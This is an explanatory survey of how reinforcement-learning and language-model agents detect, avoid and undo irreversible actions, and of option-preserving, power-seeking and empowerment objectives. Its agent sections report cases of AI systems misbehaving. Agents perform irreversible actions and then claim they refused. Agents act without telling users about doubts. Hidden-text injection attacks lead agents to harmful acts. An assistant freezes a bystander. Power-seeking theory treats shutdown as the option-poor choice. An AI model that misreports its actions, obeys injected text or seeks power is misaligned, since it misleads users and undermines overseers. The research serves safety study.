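*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) trains a neural network to predict which of two states from the same recording came first, given the pair in random order. If one state nearly always comes first, the method treats the change from it to the other as irreversible. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a glass and a rubber ball that fall from a table. The glass is always on the table before it lies shattered on the floor. The ball bounces back, so it is on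 the table first in only about half of randomly chosen pairs.

To state this exactly, let ψ(s, s′) be the probability that s comes first in a randomly drawn pair of visits to s and s′. The score of action a in state s is

score(s, a) = E[ ψ(s′, s) ]

where the average runs over the possible next states s′. It is the share of pairs in which the state after the action comes before the state in which the agent took it. The score is 0 if nobody ever returns and about 0.5 if people go back and forth all the time. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

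score(s, a) ≥ r(s, a)/2

where r(s, a) is the probability that the behaviour policy returns to s after taking a.

For example, suppose every recording starts with a user opening a closed door. Each time someone opens the door, there is a probability p that someone closes it and later opens it again. Otherwise, the door stays open and the recording ends. The score for opening the door is p/(1 + p), which is close to 0.5 if people nearly always close the door and 0.09 if they close it one time in ten.

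A low score therefore shows that the behaviour policy rarely goes back, but other policies might. To rule that out, Grinsztajn and colleagues have to assume that the behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least ρ in every state. Under that assumption, if some policy is sure to undo an action within K steps, the action's score is at least ρ^K/2. This guarantee is weak unless the action can be undone in a few steps. With three equally likely actions and an undo that takes ten steps, the bound is about 0.000008, which is too small for any network to distinguish from zero.

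The method's errors are mostly false alarms, in which it labels a reversible transition irreversible. If a transition is irreversible, no recording can contain the earlier state after the later one, so its exact score is 0. With exact scores and fully recorded states, the method would therefore catch every irreversible transition in the log, and its only mistakes would be false alarms. The practical version adds some more false alarms because it compares only events within a fixed time window, so it misses any undo that takes longer.

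### From scores to behaviour

An agent can train the network online, while it practises a task, or offline, from a fixed log. It can then use the scores to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of each action that looks irreversible, which discourages such actions but still allows them. Alternatively, a filter can reject these actions and make the agent choose again until it picks a reversible one.

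Ferret reports results on three tasks. In the first, an agent has to cross a field where walking on the grass turns it brown permanently. The reward does not depend on the state of the grass, and an ordinary agent tends to take the shortest path and spoil some of the grass. With the penalty, the agent avoided all such damage.

The second task is to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 50,000 steps. Standard learning agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000. An agent that acted at random but used the filter lasted the full 50,000 when the filter had a suitable threshold, which the researchers found by comparing several.

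The third is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, so a network could be right about 99% of the time by labelling every action reversible, without detecting any irreversible ones. On 1,000 levels, the penalty still helped a strong learning agent get stuck less often and score higher, and the agent solved virtually all of them. About half the levels need at least one irreversible push, for example because a target lies against a wall, so a filter that blocked every irreversible action would have made those levels impossible.

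### A vase, a door and a cliff

When someone knocks over a vase, every recording of the accident shows the vase intact first and broken later, so the method correctly flags the transition without anyone telling the learner that broken vases are bad. But the log must contain a broken vase, or something similar enough for the network to generalise from. The method would also flag a cook cracking an egg, because the order of events alone does not distinguish damage from progress.

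In the second case, logged users open a door but never close it, so opening it scores 0, the same as breaking the vase. The theorem does not help, because ρ is 0 for closing the door. As with the warehouse door, no statistic computed from the log can distinguish an action that can't be undone from one that users could have undone but didn't.

The cliff car fails the test in a different way. All its changes of state are irreversible, so every move correctly scores 0. Rolling from (10, 0) to (9, 1) gets the same score as accelerating from (5, 2) into the dead end at (2, 3). The filter would reject every move. The penalty would be counterproductive if the car has a fixed distance to cover, because it would apply to each move and the driver could reduce the total by driving faster.

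The result also depends on the network's inputs. If speed were the only input, changes of speed would look reversible because drivers both accelerate and brake, so accelerating from (5, 2) would look harmless. The pole-balancing task suits the method because small swings are reversible and, as Ferret notes, irreversible actions tend to make the pole fall.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) raise another objection in *REVERSAL-BENCH*. An object that has fallen to the floor out of a robot's reach lies still, so its successive states are identical, as are those of an object resting safely on the table. A classifier that only orders events cannot tell the two cases apart. The objection applies to detecting whether the current state is a trap, but not to detecting the fall itself, which happens in only one direction. An agent can therefore use event order to avoid a trap, but needs something else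 to recognise that it is already in one.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the ordering puzzle with two predictive models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the previous state from the next state and the same action. The method compares how well the two models fit each transition and uses the result to detect unfamiliar situations. This measure is a statistical proxy for irreversibility, and it can miss actions that an agent can't undo. In the car example, knowing that the driver accelerated into (2, 3) is enough to work out that the car came from (5, 2). Both models would fit that transition perfectly, even though no action leads back to (5, 2).

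### Putting the agent back

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, make four criticisms of the ordering method. It learns from the agent's own behaviour, so it may mislabel transitions that a nearly deterministic agent rarely revisits. It misses returns that take longer than its fixed window, and it uses one threshold for every state and action. It also offers no way to undo a bad step.

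Their replacement needs no neural network. After each action, the agent checks whether it returns to the state it left within K steps, and keeps a running average of how often this happens for each state and action. If it rarely returns, it subtracts a penalty from the reward. If an action turns out much worse than the agent expected, a separate rollback rule puts the agent back in its previous state.

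The running average still has the first weakness, because it converges to the probability that the agent returns under its current habits. The door that nobody closes therefore scores 0.

Sorstkins and colleagues tested the method on two small simulated tasks, each for 100,000 episodes. In one, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff, and a fall costs 100 points. In the other, a taxi delivers a passenger and loses 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off. They also tested the parts separately:

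| Agent | Falls per episode | Reward, cliff | Illegal actions per episode | Reward, taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 2.21 | −399.8 | 110.2 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.38 | −427.5 | 111.8 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 | 0.03 | −551.8 |
| Full method | 0.004 | −179.8 | 0.07 | −567.1 |

Rollback produces the whole improvement. The reversibility estimate makes the agent slightly worse, with or without rollback.

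The rollback results are also little evidence of learned caution, because the agent goes back only after it has taken a step and observed the result. In the taxi task, the full method used 111.5 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions that the plain agent committed. The reward rose by 1,086 points, about as much as cancelling 110 penalties of 10 points each would add. The agent apparently kept trying illegal actions and the simulator kept undoing them, which would not be possible with a real car that had driven off a cliff.

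Shaik and Venkataraman tested this method and several others in simulations where the agent gets no resets and the size of the trap can be adjusted. As the trap grew, every method that learned without a model of its environment became more likely to get permanently stuck. In a task where a robot arm moves objects near the edge of a table, the share of trials that ended this way rose from 10% to 95% as the safe margin shrank. When they added a shelf within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often, but the arm never got permanently stuck. The losses therefore came from irreversibility rather than the task's difficulty. One agent that planned with a learned model also got trapped while exploring, but it eventually found a fast route across the trap.

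The same project supplies a large labelled log that researchers could use to test offline learning methods. It contains 44.9 million transitions from 11 kinds of task, 28.3% of them in irreversible states. To label a state, the simulator saves it, runs a set of recovery routines, and then restores it. Shaik and Venkataraman call the labels conservative because a state counts as irreversible only if every routine fails. But the routines may miss a way back, so the labels could overstate how much is irreversible. They are still much better evidence than the absence of a recovery in an ordinary log, where none may have been attempted.

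### Asking a person

A person who understands the task can often tell quickly whether a robot could still recover. *When to Ask for Help* collects these judgments only when the agent asks for a reset. The agent trains a classifier to predict whether the agent can still return to the part of the environment where it started. If the classifier's estimate falls below 50%, the agent stops and asks for a reset. The person then resets the robot and labels the states it has passed through since the previous reset.

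The person labelling a recording only has to find the first irreversible state, because all later states are irreversible too. They can do this by binary search, checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that must contain the change, and so on. A recording of 1,000 steps needs about ten answers.

In a simulated maze, the agent needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. In two object-handling tasks, it asked for 80 and 124 resets, roughly one every 25,000 steps. It needed far fewer resets than an agent that used the ordering method of Grinsztajn and colleagues to decide when to ask. In the maze, the classifier marked nearly everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily leave. These errors did no harm because the agent had no reason to go there. However, if an agent meets its first traps late in training, the classifier may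 classify them as safe, and the agent may then stay stuck for a long time before it asks for a reset.

The labelling scheme does not depend on trial and error, so a person could apply it to an existing log. A thousand recordings of 1,000 steps each would take about 10,000 answers instead of a million. The person would label the door correctly, because they know that doors can be closed. The cliff car can never return to where it started, so the person would instead answer whether it could still have stopped, which works just as well. On a dry road, every state before a viable one is also viable, so the same search finds the moment when the driver lost control. The scheme fails for sepsis patients, because no doctor can say with confidence at which hour a death became unavoidable.

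### Classes of undo for software agents

Much of the research on reversibility in 2026 concerns language-model agents, which act by calling tools. These are software functions that might read a file, send an email or pay a bill. Such agents have an advantage over robots because people wrote their tools and can state in advance what each one does and how to reverse it.

Several groups have proposed similar classes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five, from R0 to R4, and *Revisable by Design* defines four. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) defines five types of relation, all for tools that change something.

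| If the call was a mistake | Example | Waghmare and Sufi | *Revisable by Design* | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is nothing to undo | reading a file | R0 | idempotent | – |
| an exact undo exists | creating a file | R1 | reversible | T1, T2 |
| a further action can compensate, at a cost | booking a ticket | R2 | compensable | T3 |
| recovery needs a person or open-ended effort | changing access rights | R3 | – | – |
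| nothing helps | settling a payment | R4 | irreversible | T4, T5 |

*Task-State Governance* (2026) uses three of these classes for agents that operate ordinary screens by clicking and typing. Clearing a draft is reversible, sending a mistaken notification is compensatable because a second message can correct it, and deleting an archive is irreversible.

Waghmare and Sufi count an undo as exact only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's user has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A sent message belongs in R4 even if the sender can delete it, because the reader may remember what it said.

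*Revisable by Design* uses its classes to decide how an agent should respond when the user changes the request partway through. The agent finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and has no exact undo. It goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed, and replans from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results as good as starting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. If the conflicting action is irreversible, no plan can satisfy the new request in full, however capable the agent is.

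### Who decides the class?

The makers of a tool can declare its class. Many tools already carry hints under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The hints indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy data, and whether it affects the outside world, but there is no hint for compensation.

Waghmare and Sufi compiled their own ratings for 536 tools on 20 servers. They put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. Their ratings differed from the makers' hints for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two. They rated ten tools as irreversible that the makers had marked as read-only.

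Their ratings are uncertain too. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI, only 75 ratings matched the original list, and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change. A declared class therefore relies on an uncertain human judgement instead of an uncertain log, but other people can inspect and correct that judgement.

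Kang and colleagues replace some of the declarations with inference. An expert first describes, for each tool, which other tools reverse or compensate for it. Before the agent acts, the program searches these descriptions for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, reduced by any loss such as a cancellation fee, and the lowest-scoring step determines the score of the whole sequence. The program blocks the action if no sequence exists or the score is below 0.8. It never tries the sequence, so it doesn't confirm that the undo would work.

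In a benchmark of simulated customer service, with six models tested in each of three industries, this filter raised the average reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models got worse there, and one of them lost 0.24 points on retail tasks. The reward does not measure how much harm the filter prevented. But a customer who wants to return a purchase or cancel a flight often wants an action with no exact undo, so a strict filter can block what the agent is there to do, as it would in half of all Sokoban levels.

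### Replays and recovery tests

Researchers can test a rule on recorded agent behaviour by checking where it would have stopped the agent. Waghmare and Sufi did this with 2,158 runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained attacks that used hidden text to try to make the agent do something harmful. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the responsible action in 29 successful attacks.

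A simple rule of asking the user before every change would have caught 18 of the 29. The proposed rule caught all 29, with only nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 instead of 1,895). The entire improvement came from assuming that an agent that has read private data can leak it merely by opening a web page. Without that assumption, the proposed rule also caught 18. Even the simple rule led to about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the log continues as if the user had agreed.

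Actual recovery tests are more informative, and several standard undo procedures failed them. In one test, an agent made a mistaken edit to a file, and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the mistake and the colleague's work. A procedure that merged the versions kept the colleague's work, but it left the decision to a person when both had changed the same line.

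Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem in Git, a system that programmers use to track versions of their code. The documented command for undoing a saved version (a "commit") worked in the ordinary case, but if the programmer was in the middle of merging two lines of work, it lost the record of that merge. If a colleague had saved a newer version in the meantime, the command removed that version from the history and left the agent's in place.

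Reopening a closed browser tab that held an unsent draft restored plain text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text written in a more elaborate editor.

These results fit the definition of reversibility given at the beginning, which concerns a transition between states. A tool's name is not enough to determine the reversibility class of a call. An action that was reversible when the agent took it can also become irreversible later if someone else builds on the result.

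Sometimes the agent does not know whether it has acted. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees an error, tries again and charges the customer twice. The researchers ran 2,880 pairs of trials with two small open models, each pair with one normal run and one in which a confirmation got lost.

The agents completed 83.5% of normal runs. When the confirmation got lost, they correctly completed only 46.7% of the tasks they could complete normally. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53% of trials. On five tasks where the service had no protection against duplicates, they duplicated an action every time.

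An established remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the server can detect and ignore repeats. On the three tasks where the server supported these keys, every capable agent recovered and none caused a duplicate. Across all tasks, duplicates fell only to 45%, because most servers ignored the keys. Having the agent keep its own log hardly helped, since the log could not show whether the server had received the first request. In this case, reversibility depended more on the service than on what the agent could learn.

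### What agents do before a final step

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested whether agents notice a reason to stop. In a typical task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation of Sophia Silva, and two reservations match the name. The agent has a tool that cancels irreversibly, and the researchers varied what the search tool returned. They ran 36 earlier agents and three of the newest Claude and GPT models. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead:

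| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| the only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| one of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| one of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| one of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are much more careful. When the search reported a count of two, they looked up the second reservation every time and never cancelled. The second row doesn't show that they were careless, because the search result was the same as it would be with only one reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that, before asking a question, any agent must act equally often in two cases that look the same to it. Their argument is essentially the earlier one about two worlds with the same log.

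What the user says can make agents more or less likely to go ahead. Suppose the user wants to delete a folder that contains one file. Among agents that reliably deleted folders that really were empty, 67% went ahead despite a count of one file. That share fell to 28% when the user added that the folder was empty, apparently because the false claim prompted agents to check. But in the flight example, the share that went ahead rose from 65% to 78% when the user added that there was only one reservation.

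Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool that could restore what they had cancelled. Agents that had held back now acted more often, which is reasonable if they tell the user about the doubt while there is still time to object. But of the 12 agents that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user in at most half of those runs. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that for restorable actions, an agent should act first and then notify the user. This policy would fail with such agents unless the software sends the notification itself.

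Better tools can prevent some of these mistakes. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also required the street and returned an account only if it matched, task completion stayed close to what it was with only one such customer.

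An agent's account of what it did is not reliable evidence. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. The benchmark therefore checks the record of tool calls as well as the final message.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, blame such behaviour partly on how developers train and test agents. Most benchmarks reward finished tasks, so an agent can only gain by guessing a missing detail, and it may run out of steps if it stops to ask. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that some tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

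Their remedy is to enforce pauses from outside the model. A guard blocks a tool call if required information is missing, if nobody has checked an important assumption, or if the user has not approved a binding step. The agent then has to ask, check or hand over to a person. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the guard blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions, but only between 75% and 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable.

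## Does avoiding irreversible states preserve options?

One reason to avoid an irreversible act is that someone may later want what it rules out. An option is a future state or goal that is still within reach. Economists worked out in the 1970s when keeping options open is worthwhile, and AI researchers have since built the idea into the objectives of artificial agents.

### When waiting pays

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) study choices such as whether to build on wild land when its future value is uncertain and the land can't be restored afterwards. Suppose acting now pays +10 or −6 with equal probability, an average of 2. Waiting costs 1 but reveals which payoff it will be, so the decision maker can act only if it is +10. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 10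 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 4 on average, compared with 2 for acting now.

| Situation | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| as described | 2 | 4 |
| waiting costs 3 | 2 | 2 |
| waiting costs 4 | 2 | 1 |
| waiting costs 1 but reveals nothing | 2 | 1 |
| waiting costs 1, but a bad result is free to undo | 5 | 4 |

Acting is better if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 3. It is also better if the decision maker would learn nothing by waiting, however irreversible the act is.

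In the example, waiting is worth 4 with learning and 1 without. The difference of 3 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Investment theory uses a slightly different quantity, the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which measures the net value of preservation when learning is possible (Traeger, 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). Here it is 2, the 4 from waiting minus the 2 from acting now.

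For all-or-nothing choices like this one, the chance to learn always favours keeping the option open, but not necessarily when people can choose how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. A driver at (3, 3) who holds the speed for one step to gather information can no longer stop. Precautions can be irreversible too, because money spent on specialised equipment is hard to recover.

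For an artificial agent, the new information often comes from its designers. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes design as a repeated game in which people write a reward function, watch what the agent does, and correct their mistakes. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal before anyone can tell it what that goal is.

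### Four ways to count options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when states become harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y. Without discounting, this is the probability of ever reaching y. The penalty compares the agent's state s with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

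d(s, b) = average over all states y of max{ R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 }

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most auxiliary reward i that the agent can collect after action a. The penalty is

λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where "nothing" is the action of doing nothing and λ sets the penalty's strength. It counts gains in ability as well as losses, partly because an agent could gain ability by evading correction.

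In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the agent instead earns a bonus for being able to carry out an unknown next task:

bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ]

Task i is to reach a particular goal state. F(i) is the probability of task i, and Nᵢ is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach that state. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β is the weight of the bonus.

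Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence its later state. It is the largest mutual information between the two:

E(s) = max over action distributions of I(actions; state after H steps)

In a deterministic environment, an agent's empowerment over H steps is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after H steps. *Empowerment* (2013) explains this result, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves it again.

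For example, suppose a room has four cells in a square, and one cell holds a vase that breaks if the agent enters. The room has seven possible states: three with the vase intact and the agent in one of the other cells, and four with the vase broken. The agent can reach all seven from any intact state, but after breaking the vase it can reach only the four with the vase broken.

| Measure | Vase intact | Vase broken | Loss |
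|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states within reach | 7/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Future-task bonus at the end, almost no discounting | β | 0.57β | 0.43β |
| Empowerment, at least three steps | 2.81 bits | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |

The relative reachability penalty is the 3/7 in the first row, if the baseline is a room with an intact vase. For attainable utility, suppose the only auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step that starts with an intact vase, and γ = 0.9. Doing nothing is worth 10 and breaking the vase is worth 1, so the penalty is 0.9λ.

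A designer does not need to specify each side effect to avoid, such as breaking a vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli drew their auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a small grid world. Most random rewards favour some of the states that an accident would put out of reach, so the accident reduces how much the agent can earn under many of them.

### Reversible acts and lost options

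If an agent can undo an action with certainty, and time does not matter, the action removes none of its options, because the agent can go back and reach everything it could have reached before. Avoiding irreversible transitions therefore preserves options, as long as nothing else removes them in the meantime.

Every action rules out some option, even if only the chance to have spent the time differently. Knowing that an action is irreversible does not tell us how much it limits later options. A penalty for being unable to return to the starting state is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so once a task requires one irreversible step, the penalty no longer discourages further irreversible steps.

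Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with several small tasks. In one, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it into a corner traps it for good, while pushing it sideways leaves it movable, but neither allows an exact return to the start. In another, the agent collects coins, which disappear, and has to get around boxes that it could push against a wall. The table gives the number of side effects per episode:

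| Agent | Vase | Box | Two coins, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward for being able to return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Counting options therefore works much better than a yes-or-no test of reversibility. The exact version ran out of memory on a task with a third coin and a third box. The network could handle that task but caused about one side effect per episode.

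Counting has its own problem, because it treats all states as equally important. Suppose a room contains a priceless vase and a cheap dial with 100 settings, and either can be broken. Ignoring the agent's position, there are 2 × 101 = 202 states. Breaking the vase leaves 101 of them reachable and incurs a penalty of 0.5, while breaking the dial leaves only 2 and incurs a penalty of 0.99. Describing the dial in more detail would further increase the penalty for breaking it.

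Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. This would fix the example, but someone would then have to say which options matter, and a general measure was meant to make that unnecessary.

Another limitation of empowerment is that it depends only on the total number of options, so it may not change if an agent destroys one option and creates another. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and leaves a vase to be destroyed in its place. Relative reachability would penalise the loss of the vase, but it gives no credit for new options, such as the places people can reach after an agent builds a bridge.

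### Compared with what?

The penalties also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi away. The future-task agent did the same when it had no baseline.

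An agent avoids this if its baseline is the state the world would be in had it never acted, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this baseline can reward an agent for undoing good work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it counts as a deviation from the baseline. With discounting, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

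The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to put it back. To detect delayed damage, the method also predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. In the 2018 tests, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline avoided both taking the sushi and returning the vase.

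The 2020 paper gives a case where the stepwise baseline fails. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent receives a penalty for opening the door, because the method predicts that the vase will break. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper therefore returns to comparing with a world in which the agent never acted. The vase is intact in that world, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

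The agent has the same incentive to close the door as to put the rescued vase back on the belt, because both actions bring the world closer to how it would be without the agent. A baseline treats cleaning up a mess and undoing a rescue alike unless it includes some judgement about which result is better.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor description of normal behaviour. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car judged against this baseline gets no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, since the crash would have spilled it too.

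### What the measures need from a log

Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability from the transitions their agent had experienced. They began by treating all distinct states as unreachable from one another, then connected them as the agent moved. The same procedure works on a log if the rules are deterministic, but missing transitions can make the penalty too high or too low. For example, if nobody in the log closes a door, opening it is penalised as if it could not be undone. The penalty for breaking a vase is too low if the log never shows anyone putting flowers in it, because it leaves out the loss of that option.

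The log also has to show what happens when the agent does nothing. In 2020 the researchers estimated this from cases where their agent stayed put. Where they had no such cases, they assumed the state would not change. That assumption is reasonable for a box in a room but would be badly wrong for a moving car.

Attainable utility has an advantage with logged data because the designer chooses the auxiliary rewards. A computer can add them to old log entries and learn from the same log many times. But each reward may have a different best policy, and the log has to cover all of those policies. As in dead-end discovery, the learner also has to guess the values of untried actions.

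Calculating empowerment requires knowing the effect of every action, but a log directly shows only how strongly the recorded actions influenced what followed. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example with a large set of actions, all but one of which have the same effect. If an agent chooses each action equally often, the mutual information between its actions and their effects is about 0.05 nats. Its empowerment is 0.69 nats, or one bit, because it can choose between two distinct effects. A person can therefore look powerless in a log because they had little reason to use a power they had.

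Logged data does not determine how strong the penalty should be. In the grid worlds of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, an agent with a penalty weight λ above 1 never ended an episode by reaching its goal, because ending the episode removes all auxiliary rewards and so incurs the full penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running and guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This requires new feedback, which a fixed log cannot provide.

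### Keeping one's own options open

An agent that keeps its own options open may end up taking control away from others. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the average success an agent could have across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

The average is over reward functions R, and V* is the value of the best policy for each R. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state from which the agent can choose one of k permanent final states has a POWER of k/(k + 1). This is 0.5 for one final state, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten.

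The main theorem applies to environments with a symmetry in which one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus more. For most reward functions, the best policy takes the choice with more options. For example, suppose one door leads to one final state and another leads to three, with each state's reward drawn independently from the same distribution. A patient agent will choose the second door three times in four, because that is how often the best state is behind it. Shutdown resembles the first door, since it leaves an agent with a single outcome.

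Researchers dispute how much this implies about real systems. The theorem describes optimal policies, and Turner, Smith and colleagues leave extending it to trained agents for later work. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither such theorems nor the leading informal arguments support a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is a serious existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that this leaves many pairs of options unranked, so it often does not help predict what an agent will choose.

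The dispute matters less for an agent whose designers reward it for having options. Such an agent seeks power because that is its objective, whether or not other agents seek power by default. The danger is greatest when an agent maximises its own empowerment. Relative reachability doesn't reward an agent for gaining options, and attainable utility preservation penalises it for gaining them.

Even so, these penalties measure what the agent can reach. Suppose a robot locks a room and keeps the key. It can unlock the door at any time, so its relative reachability penalty without discounting is zero, but the person who lives there can no longer use the room.

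### Keeping other people's options open

Some researchers therefore reward an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment. The assistant can then help without guessing what the person wants. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what this does to other people nearby. They generated 400 small grids in which an assistant moves boxes that block a user and a bystander. One version of the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

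| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander to keep them out of the user's way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the other version had less reason to do this because it already expected the bystander to move at random.

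These percentages also depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts behind a box in a corner and the assistant never moves the box. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing.

In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective raised that empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and there is no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

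Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an answer. They measure power by how well a person could attain each of many possible goals, taking human error into account. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a list of axioms. If C(g) is the discounted probability that a person would attain goal g if they pursued it, then

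individual power I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

total power P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the first sum runs over goals and the second over people. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, and a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is worth nothing. The exponent ξ protects people with little power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have one bit each, so P = 0. If one of them loses their only choice, P stays below zero however much power the other gains.

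In a small test, a robot had to help a person behind a locked door without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

The measure also gives the robot a reason to check before it carries out an irreversible command. If people give the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%, the robot does best by asking for confirmation once. As in the economic example, a small delay is worthwhile because it provides information.

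Other consequences are less welcome. Heitzig and Potham expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helps them coordinate, and that it might gain more power than the people it helps. The calculation also relies on a model of how people behave and a list of their possible goals, and errors in either could make the robot's effect on people look better than it is.

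Goals are included because influence alone can be useless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that rewiring an interface can make every goal fail without changing how much information people's actions carry. For example, if each of a lift's four buttons leads to the wrong floor, passengers still have two bits of influence over where the lift goes, but nobody who trusts the labels arrives where they want to be.

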